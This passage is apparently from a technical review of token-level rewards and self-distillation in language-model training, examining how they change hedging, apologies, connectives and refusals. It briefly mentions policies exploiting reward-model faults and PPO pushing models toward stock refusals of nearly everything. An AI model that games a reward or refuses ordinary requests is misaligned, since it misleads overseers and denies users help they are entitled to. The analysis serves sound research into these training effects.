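Chan and colleagues acknowledge that making a reward easier to optimise could also worsen over-optimisation. They found no more of it than with ordinary RLHF, but they say they did not explore the question fully. One of their plots of reward against KL divergence shows Attention Based Credit earning more reward at almost every distance from the starting policy, but a policy exploiting a fault in the reward model could produce the same plot. AlpacaEval's automatic judge provides better evidence because it didn't use that reward model. It preferred the Attention Based Credit model's replies to the ordinary PPO model's 69% of the time.

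Li and colleagues' results are less reassuring. With Llama 3 on question answering, RED raised the average reward from 3.97 to 5.63. GPT-4 chose the PPO model in 38.0% of its comparisons with the supervised model and the supervised model in 25.5%, a margin of 12.5 points. RED's margin over the supervised model was 13.0 points, only 0.5 points more despite its higher reward. In a direct comparison, GPT-4 chose RED over PPO by 41% to 29%. RED also moved further from the starting policy early in training, so part of its higher reward may reflect stronger optimisation.

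In one test, they trained LLaMA with RLOO on a combination of a helpfulness score and a harmfulness score. With RED dividing the rewards, the helpfulness score rose from 1.33 to 2.27, but the share of safe replies fell from 44% to 37%. In most of their other safety tests, RED improved both measures.

None of the papers on Attention Based Credit, RED or DATC counts apologies, hedges or compliments before and after training. Chan and colleagues came closest with an experiment on film reviews, where a classifier of positive sentiment supplied the reward. Whether the reward was split equally among tokens or divided by Attention Based Credit, the policy earned more when it wrote longer reviews. It may have been adding more words of praise, but the paper reports rewards and doesn't count those words.

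Li and colleagues asked 20 people to check RED's token rewards, and the raters judged 97% of the examples reasonable. The raters were told to consider only the most important words, so they would probably miss a small bonus for a polite phrase.

The replies that Li and colleagues print give mixed evidence. Asked for a man's email address, a model trained with RED refused and added, "We apologize for the inconvenience caused." The matching model without RED did not apologise. Asked about money that a stranger had dropped, the same kind of RED model wrote "important" eight times in one rambling reply, while its counterpart didn't use the word. With a different way of combining the rewards, the model without RED was the repetitive one. Models trained with and without RED both wrote "it's also worth noting that" when asked about soap operas. A handful of selected replies can't show how often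 the models used any of these phrases.

*Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, by Zhou, Ji and colleagues, comes closest to a controlled test. The researchers trained a model to rewrite rejected replies as preferred ones and to copy preferred replies unchanged. A new reply gets 1 point for each token until it first differs from this model's version. After that, it loses a point for each token that differs from what the model would write next and gets nothing for tokens that match. The researchers then trained policies with PPO in two ways, giving the points token by token or giving their sum at the end, so that only the division of the total among tokens differed.

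Their safety test used data on which ordinary PPO tends to make a model answer nearly everything with a stock refusal such as "sorry but I cannot assist with that". A separate reward model measured how useful the replies were, and GPT-4 compared their safety with the starting model's:

| Training | Usefulness, Gemma 2B | Usefulness, Llama 2 7B | Safety win rate, Gemma 2B | Safety win rate, Llama 2 7B |
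|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | −3.45 | −2.65 | 50% | 50% |
| Ordinary reward model | −9.57 | −12.23 | 59% | 60% |
| Token points, paid as a sum | −9.16 | −8.22 | 71% | 64% |
| Token points, paid individually | −4.14 | −4.03 | 88% | 81% |

Giving each token its own points preserved most of the models' usefulness and made them safer. Zhou and colleagues interpret the other versions' loss of usefulness as a sign of stock refusals. If they are right, rewarding tokens individually made an apologetic phrase less common. One possible reason is that a short refusal has few tokens to penalise, so when the points are summed, it can score higher than a long, mostly good answer.

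The comparison uses usefulness scores as an indirect measure of refusals instead of counting them, and the two ways of assigning rewards gave almost the same result on MT-Bench, a general test of chat quality. The token rewards also came from a model built to judge individual tokens. Dividing the score of an ordinary reward model, which may favour the apology, could have the opposite effect.

Dividing the score among tokens made little difference to another habit, writing longer summaries. When the researchers trained Gemma 2B to summarise dialogues with an ordinary reward model, its summaries became about 10% longer. With the token points, their length stayed within 1.4% of the original, whether PPO applied the points individually or as a sum.

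## Hedging words when a teacher scores every token

Token-level scores can come from a teacher model instead of a reward model. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response, and the teacher scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. Nobody has to grade the response as a whole. The method is "on-policy" because the student learns from its own text, mistakes included, instead of imitating the teacher's. Hedges and other small words often receive a stronger signal than the words that carry the substance, but findings differ on whether hedges then become rarer or more common.

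### The teacher's signal

For each token *y*<sub>t</sub> that the student π<sub>S</sub> writes, the teacher π<sub>T</sub> supplies the signal

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where *c* is any extra information the teacher has. The signal is positive when the teacher finds the token more likely than the student does, and training then makes the token more common.

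The teacher is often a larger model, but it can also be the student itself with a hint. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) used such a self-teacher for mathematics. Its prompt contains the problem, a reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. At each point in the student's response, the self-teacher predicts the next token, but it never writes a response of its own.

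Suppose the student writes "maybe" after giving it a probability of 20%. The self-teacher is given the solution, which makes a hedge less likely, so it assigns "maybe" only 5%. The signal is ln(0.05/0.20), or −1.39. Later the student writes the correct digit "4", which it gave 90% and the self-teacher gave 95%, for a signal of +0.05. The signal on the hedge is about 26 times as large in magnitude, even though the answer depends on the digit.

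The penalty on "maybe" shrinks as the student adapts. It is −0.69 once the student's probability has fallen to 10%, and zero at 5%, where the student matches the fixed teacher. By contrast, a reward model's mistaken bonus keeps raising a phrase's probability until a KL penalty stops it.

The contrast between the hedge and the digit also depends on the measure. In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues compared the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, not only the one the student wrote. The push on a token's raw score is then the teacher's probability minus the student's, which is −0.15 for "maybe" and +0.05 for "4". This makes the push on the hedge three times as large as the push on the digit, rather than 26 times.

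### Style words and mathematical words

To see where the signal falls, Zhao and colleagues made a list of style words and a list of mathematics words. The style list includes "maybe", "perhaps", "wait" and "hmm", but also "because", "therefore", "first", "method" and "simple". The mathematics list includes "prime", "fraction" and "equation", and they counted numerals and operators as mathematics too. They measured the KL divergence between teacher and student at each token on ten problems.

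The average divergence was 5 to 13 times as high for style words as for mathematical ones. The ratio depended on the size of the Qwen3 model and on whether each side used "thinking mode", in which the model writes a long trace of reasoning before answering. In the 8-billion-parameter model with thinking mode on for both sides, the average was 0.42 for style words and 0.04 for mathematical ones. Hedges are a small part of the style list, so these figures don't show how much of the divergence came from hedges.

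Zhao and colleagues limited the imbalance by capping how much any one vocabulary entry can add to the divergence at a given position. Suppose that, where the student might write "maybe", the teacher gives "so" a probability of 70% and the student gives it 30%. That entry contributes 0.7 ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.59. A cap of 0.5 would hold its contribution constant, so the entry would no longer affect the update. Most of the push against "maybe" came from raising the probability of "so", and without that it would shrink from −0.15 to about −0.01. The cap needs no list of words, and it would limit a digit in the same way. In a test on the smallest model, it prevented a decline in accuracy during training.

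A training signal that falls largely on style can still improve a model's mathematics somewhat. After 100 training steps, the smallest model's average on three competition benchmarks rose from 37.1% to 42.5%, while GRPO reached 37.7% at best. The larger models gained less than two points.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured the divergence on hedges. The average across 1,642 frequent tokens was 0.076. The most common form of "Wait" had 1.9 times that average, and one form of "Hmm" had 6.8 times. Other hedges, including "maybe", "perhaps" and "might", fell in between. But "Wait" was so common that its total divergence was about eight times that of that form of "Hmm".

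### Two teachers for the same student

The hint may be one reason the signal falls on style. Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLCSD* that a model that has seen the solution writes more briefly and assertively, whether or not the solution is right. They measured an average signal size of 0.263 on formatting and discourse words, compared with 0.083 on numbers, operators and mathematical symbols.

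But a teacher without a hint can produce the same pattern. Pan and colleagues compared two 4-billion-parameter teachers for one small student, using 200 mathematics problems. One was an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3, and the other was a base model trained only with GRPO on mathematics, so its style remained closer to the student's. The tokens with the largest divergence for the instruction-tuned teacher included "The", "If", "Thus", "Therefore", paragraph breaks and the end-of-response marker. For the GRPO-trained teacher, they were mostly digits, operators and words such as "subsets".

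The instruction-tuned teacher averaged 34.9% on three mathematics benchmarks, slightly above the other teacher's 32.5%, but its student did worse, averaging 15.7% against 20.7%. Both teachers scored every token, so fine-grained scoring alone can't explain why one teacher's signal fell on connectives. The difference in style between teacher and student is a better explanation. Neither teacher's 15 highest-scoring tokens included a hedge, though, so this comparison is about phrasing in general rather than hedging.

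### The opposite-verdict test

He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, tested whether a self-teacher's signal can tell good reasoning from bad. They collected 400 reasoning traces, four for each of 100 mathematics problems. Without changing a word of any trace, they had the model that wrote it compute the probability of every token three times: with no comment, after a verdict that the solution was correct and brilliant, and after a verdict that it was wrong and incoherent. For each token, this gives two shifts:

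$$z_t^{\pm} = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, c^{\pm}, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Praise and condemnation rarely moved a token in opposite directions. They would have done so if the shifts reflected the verdict, as good and bad grades do under GRPO. More than 80% of tokens hardly moved under either verdict. Between 8.2% and 10.4% moved noticeably under both, and 91.4% to 95.8% of these moved in the same direction, depending on model size.

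The tokens that moved most were words that a writer could easily replace, such as "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore", while digits and operators barely moved. The paper's counts also give the direction. This table shows how often each word's log-probability rose or fell by more than 0.1:

| Word | Praise: rose | Praise: fell | Condemnation: rose | Condemnation: fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Maybe" | 767 | 1,697 | 1,054 | 2,531 |
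| "Wait" | 1,498 | 2,041 | 1,654 | 3,733 |
| "Therefore" | 772 | 3,566 | 793 | 6,028 |
| "But" | 3,855 | 2,387 | 6,248 | 3,158 |
| "The" | 8,328 | 4,652 | 13,979 | 5,530 |

"Maybe" fell more than twice as often as it rose, even after the model had read that its solution was wrong, when doubt seems most appropriate. "Therefore" fell even more consistently, so the shifts weren't a general move from doubt to confidence.

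Self-distillation normally supplies a solution, which contains far more information than a verdict. He and colleagues therefore repeated the test once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one, this time looking at every possible next token. Of the entries that moved noticeably with the correct solution, about 64% moved the same way with the incorrect one and about 20% moved the opposite way. With verdicts, the figures were about 78% and 14%. Supplying a solution thus makes the signal somewhat more informative, but most of it still doesn't depend on whether the solution is correct.

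A shift in the same direction under both verdicts isn't always a fault, since a clumsy step might deserve a lower probability either way. The test shows only that the direction of a shift is weak evidence of whether the answer was correct.

### Following the shifts, or discounting them

He and colleagues then tried using the shifts to decide which tokens to reward. They started from GRPO and gave the self-teacher the correct answer as its hint. When a token's shift exceeded a threshold, the shift's direction determined whether training rewarded or penalised the token, and the GRPO advantage set only the size of the reward or penalty. With the highest threshold, this reversed GRPO's direction for about 1.5% of tokens.

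Every version of the trial collapsed within about 30 updates. The share of correct answers fell from roughly 80% to zero, and the responses ran to the 20,480-token limit, repeating words such as "the" and "but". He and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance in the table, where both words rise more often than they fall. A wrong response could now earn reward for its "but", so bad results no longer limited the word's use.

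In the "maybe" example, the penalty disappears once the student matches the teacher. The trial also removed this limit by counting only the direction of a shift, not its size, so the reward for "but" would not shrink as the two probabilities approached each other. If the self-teacher was also changing with the student, making "but" more likely for the student could make it more likely for the self-teacher too.

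In this trial, a token-level signal made surface words more common even though the test for a correct answer stayed the same. But the trial changed both which tokens earned reward and how finely it assigned the reward, and the text broke down, which is far more severe than a verbal tic.

The remedy keeps GRPO's direction for every token and gives slightly less credit to the sensitive ones. If *s* is the larger of a token's two shifts in absolute value, its weight is

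$$w = 1 - 0.2\left(1-e^{-10(s-0.05)}\right) \quad \text{for } s \ge 0.05,$$

and 1 otherwise. A "Wait" with a shift of 0.25 gets a weight of 0.83, and no token gets less than 0.8. The method then rescales the weights within each response to average 1. Across five benchmarks, accuracy averaged 53.7% with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, compared with 49.0% for ordinary GRPO, and 73.3% with the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 71.2%.

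These gains don't prove that surface words should get less credit, because giving them slightly more also improved on GRPO, though by less. When He and colleagues allowed that credit to fall by up to 50% or 100%, training collapsed. Words like "but" and "so" apparently need some credit for a model to keep a long argument coherent.

Pan and colleagues propose a different correction. They show the self-teacher a correct solution, then use the same prompt to show it one of the student's wrong attempts, also labelled correct. They subtract the second signal from the first. If both solutions lower the probability of "maybe" from 20% to 5%, the difference is zero and the hedge gets no special treatment. The difference can change the size of GRPO's advantage but not its sign. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this method raised average accuracy in mathematics to 78.4%, compared with 77.0% for GRPO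 and 74.8% for the same method with only the correct solution. It also kept responses from getting shorter, which may have preserved some hedges, but neither paper reports how often hedges appeared after training with its correction.

### When hedges become rarer

Kim and colleagues counted ten markers of uncertainty: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". They first measured how a hint changes a model's writing before any training. The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, answered 100 problems that it found difficult but could sometimes solve:

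| What the model saw | Correct | Tokens per response | Markers per response | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution and its reasoning trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

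Giving the self-teacher the full solution cut the number of markers by 95%. Much of that drop came from shorter responses, but the rate per 1,000 tokens, calculated here from the two averages, also fell by two thirds. Without the reasoning trace in the solution, the rate hardly changed. The self-teacher therefore reduces hedging much more when its input includes all the reasoning.

The student also expressed less uncertainty after self-distillation with full solutions. GPT-5.4 counted an average of 9.2 expressions of uncertainty per response, down from 21.4 before training. Accuracy on the AIME24 mathematics competition fell by about 40%. GRPO raised the count to 24.4 and slightly improved accuracy.

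Updating the self-teacher along with the student made the loss worse, because the student became more confident, which made the next self-teacher more confident still. Asking the self-teacher to express as much uncertainty as possible raised markers from 8.8 to 31.4 per response, but this helped only a little, and training still reduced accuracy substantially.

A response-level reward can also make hedges much more common. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off, GRPO quickly lengthened the responses and added hedges, and accuracy on the AMC23 competition rose by about 36 points. With thinking mode on, the model already hedged heavily, and GRPO reduced the hedging while accuracy stayed roughly level. In both cases the reward measured only whether the answer was correct, so whether hedging rose or fell seems to have depended on how much the model hedged at the start.

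### When hedges become more common

Arib, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *Teach Yourself Where to Look*, found that self-distillation had the opposite effect. When they trained Qwen3-4B with Zhao and colleagues' method, the average number of the same ten markers per response rose by 70.9% on four mathematics benchmarks. The increase was only 4.4% with their own method, which also trains the student to attend to the same earlier parts of the response as the self-teacher.

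Longer responses have room for more hedges, and responses under Zhao and colleagues' method grew from about 1,100 to 6,100 tokens during training. But length doesn't explain the whole gap in hedging between the two methods, because a gap remained among both correct and incorrect responses after Arib and colleagues adjusted for length. The additional hedging didn't help accuracy, which fell on average from 46.8% to 42.4% under Zhao and colleagues' method and rose to 50.8% under the attention method.

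A difference in thinking mode might explain the disagreement. In the self-distillation runs where Kim and colleagues found hedges suppressed, teacher and student used the same mode. Zhao and colleagues paired a student with thinking mode off with a teacher that had it on. A teacher in thinking mode may assign hedges a high probability even when it is given the solution. If it assigns "maybe" a probability of 30% where the student assigns 5%, the signal is ln(0.30/0.05), or +1.79, so the same formula promotes the hedge.

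Kim and colleagues tried the mixed arrangement on a smaller Qwen3 model. Responses became longer and more accurate at first, but accuracy later declined. When the teacher and the student both had thinking mode on, length, hedging and accuracy all fell throughout. If Arib and colleagues kept Zhao and colleagues' mixed arrangement, the teacher's style could have produced much of the growth.

The studies differed in other ways too. Kim and colleagues trained all the model's parameters and used correct solutions from the model itself as hints. Arib and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters and took their solutions from an existing collection. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time, so the thinking modes are only the most plausible explanation. Scoring every token can make hedging words more or less likely, and the sign of the teacher's signal determines the immediate direction.

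### What hedges do in a reasoning trace

Hedges seem to help a model reach correct answers. Kim and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on each of two sets of 800 correct responses. The model had written the first set from the problems alone and the second with the solutions in view, so the second contained far fewer hedges. Accuracy on AIME24 fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the first set and to 20.2% after training on the second. On the easier MATH500, it fell from 92.2% to 65.5% with the second set.

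Besides having fewer hedges, the responses in the second set were about 2,000 tokens long instead of 12,000, and they left out many of the checks and abandoned attempts that help a model solve a problem without seeing the solution. Imitating them could have harmed the model even if they had kept every hedge.

A second experiment targets the words more directly. During GRPO, the researchers gave each of the ten markers an advantage of at most −0.5, even in correct responses:

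$$\tilde A_t = \min(A_t, -0.5).$$

Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation. This is good evidence that suppressing the words lowers accuracy. The effect may be indirect, because a model that can't write "wait" may also skip the check that would have followed.

An earlier paper by much of the same team, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), tested adding doubt instead. The researchers took failed attempts by two base models, cut them off partway and let the models continue, sometimes after inserting a short phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" The phrase didn't identify the mistake, yet about 15% of the failed attempts then reached the right answer. Some also recovered without a phrase because the model had another try, but almost none did when 90% of the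 failed attempt was kept, so the inserted words must have influenced what came next.

Models' own doubts are much less accurate than this might suggest. The paper also examined cases in which four reasoning models questioned an earlier step without hitting an obvious error. On average, only 24.4% of these doubts arose when the reasoning had gone wrong. A hedge can still be useful as a prompt to check, even when it is a poor sign of a mistake.

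In the self-distillation study, Kim and colleagues found that models tend to hedge where they are unsure of the next token. The average entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens, was 1.34 at the ten markers and 0.385 overall. They interpret this as evidence that hedges express real uncertainty. Some of the uncertainty could be about wording, because "maybe", "perhaps" and "alternatively" often fit equally well in the same place.

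Hedges are also more useful in some tasks than in others. In an earlier study of chemistry questions, self-distillation produced shorter, less hesitant and more accurate responses than GRPO. Kim and colleagues point out that those questions came from only six types, so the test problems were familiar. Their own mathematics training covered about 14,000 distinct problems, and the test problems were new. A model that has learned the procedure can often do without "wait", but on an unfamiliar problem it may need to detect that its first approach has failed.

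### Hedges addressed to users

A "wait" in a reasoning trace can lead the model to go back over its work, while a hedge in the final answer, such as "This is probably safe to eat", helps the user judge how far to rely on that answer. Removing the hedge might not change the answer's accuracy, but it could lead someone to trust a guess. Mathematics benchmarks wouldn't detect that harm.

Reasoning traces and advice to users also share only some of these markers. "Wait" and "hmm" are common in reasoning traces but unusual in advice, while the reverse is true of "I'm not a doctor, but". Even a shared word such as "might" can introduce an idea to try in a reasoning trace and a warning in advice.

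A self-teacher's suppression of hedges could still carry over. Suppose a student answers a factual question and gives "probably" a probability of 30% just before the answer. A self-teacher that has been shown the correct answer gives the word only 5%, for a signal of −1.79. With the same two probabilities, the signal would be the same whether the student had learned the answer or was guessing. Over many questions, the student could learn the self-teacher's confident tone without its knowledge of the answers. Annotators' preference for confident answers could also reduce hedging, but here the cause would be the correct answer shown to the self-teacher.

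Kim and colleagues warn that suppressing expressions of uncertainty may lead to wrong answers "with unwarranted confidence", although their experiments measured mathematical accuracy, not whether the model's expressed confidence was justified. To test the concern, a developer could train a model on factual questions with and without a hinted self-teacher, then compare how often each version's final answers are right with and without hedges. Users would lose useful warnings if self-distillation removed hedges mainly from wrong answers, but the remaining hedges would become more informative if it removed them mainly from right ones.

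Teachers could promote courteous phrases in a similar way. If the hint were an example reply that opened with "Great question!", the self-teacher might give that opening a probability of 40% where the student gave it 10%. Each use would then receive a signal of +1.39, and the student's probability would move toward 40%. These studies counted hedges and connectives in mathematics, so they don't show how often this happens with compliments or apologies in conversation.
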